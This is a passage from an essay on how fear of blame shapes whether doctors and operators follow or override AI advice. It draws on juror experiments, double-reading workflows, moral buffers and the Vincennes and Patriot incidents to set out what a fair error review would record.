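| Doctor overrides the AI | Wrong decision, about 75% of jurors blame the doctor | Right decision, nothing to sue over |

Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong in a particular case. If both kinds of error would harm the patient equally, the doctor should override the AI whenever *q* is above 50%. But her chance of being blamed is 0.75(1 − *q*) if she overrides and 0.50*q* if she follows, so if she wants to avoid blame, she will override only when *q* is above 60%.

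Suppose the doctor faces 100 cases in which the AI has a 55% chance of being wrong. If she overrides it every time, she makes 45 errors, and a randomly chosen juror would blame her for about 34 of them. If she follows it every time, she makes 55 errors but would be blamed for only about 28, so she faces less blame even though ten more patients receive the wrong decision.

This calculation simplifies the evidence. The participants read short descriptions instead of hearing a trial. A radiologist who misses the same bleed as the AI may have reached that conclusion independently. The experiment also measured jurors' opinions, not radiologists' behavior, so it does not show that fear of blame makes doctors defer to AI. Writing about managers, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla say in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often makes people work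 harder and decide better, but that trying to anticipate what a third party wants can sometimes lead to a worse decision.

Such pressure can sometimes improve accuracy. The advised person in the worked example, who overrides good advice too often, gets about 812 of 1,000 decisions right. If fear of blame halved all their overrides, good and bad, the total would rise to about 856. The same change would lower the skilled reviewer's total from 930 to 915, because she chooses her overrides well. Unequal blame may therefore help a hospital's weaker reviewers while discouraging the reviewers whose overrides improve accuracy.

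#### Reading the scan twice

The same research group then tested whether a different procedure would change the blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, but 74.7% of participants sided with the patient after the single reading and 52.9% after the double reading. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, but they were 41% more likely.

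If 52.9% of jurors, instead of 75%, blame a doctor for overriding a correct AI, and 50% still blame a doctor for following a wrong one, then overriding becomes safer for the doctor when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds about 51%, instead of 60%. This is close to the 50% threshold above which overriding is better for the patient. A double reading might therefore free doctors to use their judgement.

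Double reading could also protect the doctor without helping the patient. In *From Tool to Teammate*, giving an opinion before seeing the AI's made little difference to clinicians' scores, so a hospital that introduced double reading to reduce lawsuits would still have to measure whether it reduced errors. The record of the first reading could count against a radiologist who spotted the bleed but changed her mind after seeing the AI's opinion. Neither experiment covered that situation.

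Telling jurors how often an AI is wrong also makes them more lenient. Brown University reports that when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to one-third once they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also softened judgements of radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. But this may not remove the incentive to defer. If blame falls by a third both for wrongly deferring and for wrongly overriding, overriding is still safer only when the AI is more than 60% likely to be wrong.

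All these cases involved missed abnormalities. When an AI flags a healthy scan as abnormal and the radiologist agrees, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, which is probably less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame would then accept nearly every warning, and more healthy patients would have biopsies.

### Using AI to feel less responsible

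Some people involve an AI in a decision because they want to feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT would then carry out the transfer by giving the other person a payment code. About 35% involved ChatGPT, and they gave away significantly less money than those who didn't.

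Generally generous people, who presumably feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. This suggests that its help did not appeal mainly to people who had already decided to be selfish. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that AI offers an easy way to shed moral responsibility, and one that is hard for others to detect.

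The experiment suggests that organisations should not assume people want to make difficult decisions themselves. A manager who has to dismiss ten employees might welcome a program that ranks them, even if she could rank them better herself. The experiment was about fairness, so it does not show that delegation makes medical or military decisions less accurate.

Cummings calls an interface that has this effect a "moral buffer", because it lets people distance themselves from harm they cause. She compares it to physical distance in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to someone who was secretly an actor. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when that person was elsewhere and out of contact. Milgram did not test computers, so this is an analogy, but cadets who received AI advice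 in the later experiments did report feeling less responsible.

Cummings also suggests having as few people as possible share a decision, because people often try less hard in a group. Even in a hybrid confirmation tree, a first reader who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may take less care.

### What a fair review would record

After an error, investigators can easily blame the person nearest the decision, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. To judge that person fairly, they need to record what information she had at the time, how long she had to use it, what training she had received and whether she had the authority to act on her doubts.

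The information available to the person deciding includes the AI's output, the software version, and anything else on the screen or within reach. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The controllers believed it was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Cummings explains that their display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so they had to work this out during combat by comparing readings from different moments. An inquiry that recorded only that the altitude data was available would have missed this difficulty.

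Even people's honest accounts of how they made a decision are not enough. In the 1998 experiment, pilots who gave such accounts tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A hospital should therefore save what the screen showed and the doctor's first judgement, if she recorded one, as well as the log of reviewers' actions that sceptics propose.

A review often has to consider the operator's time and training together. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and they acknowledged lacking training in a very complex system. Ten seconds might be enough only for someone who has practised with that type of false alarm. The review should therefore record whether the operator had practised with the current version and with similar failures,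 and how many other decisions she was handling at the time.

Formal authority can also be misleading. A nurse may have the right to reject a program's recommendation but know that her manager reprimanded the last two colleagues who did. The review should record whether she needed permission to reject it, how long permission would have taken to get, what alternative she had, and what usually happened to people who overrode the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly traces errors to the user, the technical design and the organisation.

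The review also needs to compare the error with decisions that turned out well. Suppose a doctor overrides the AI in ten cases where, given her evidence, it has a 70% chance of being wrong. On average, she will make three errors, compared with seven if she had followed it. If the hospital examines only her three errors, she will look reckless, and her colleagues will learn to follow the AI.

The person who made the decision should answer for the error if the record shows that she had the relevant information, enough time, suitable training and real authority, but did not look at the information. If the Patriot operators could not have made a useful check in ten seconds, the inquiry should question the people who set that limit and put the operators at the controls without enough training.
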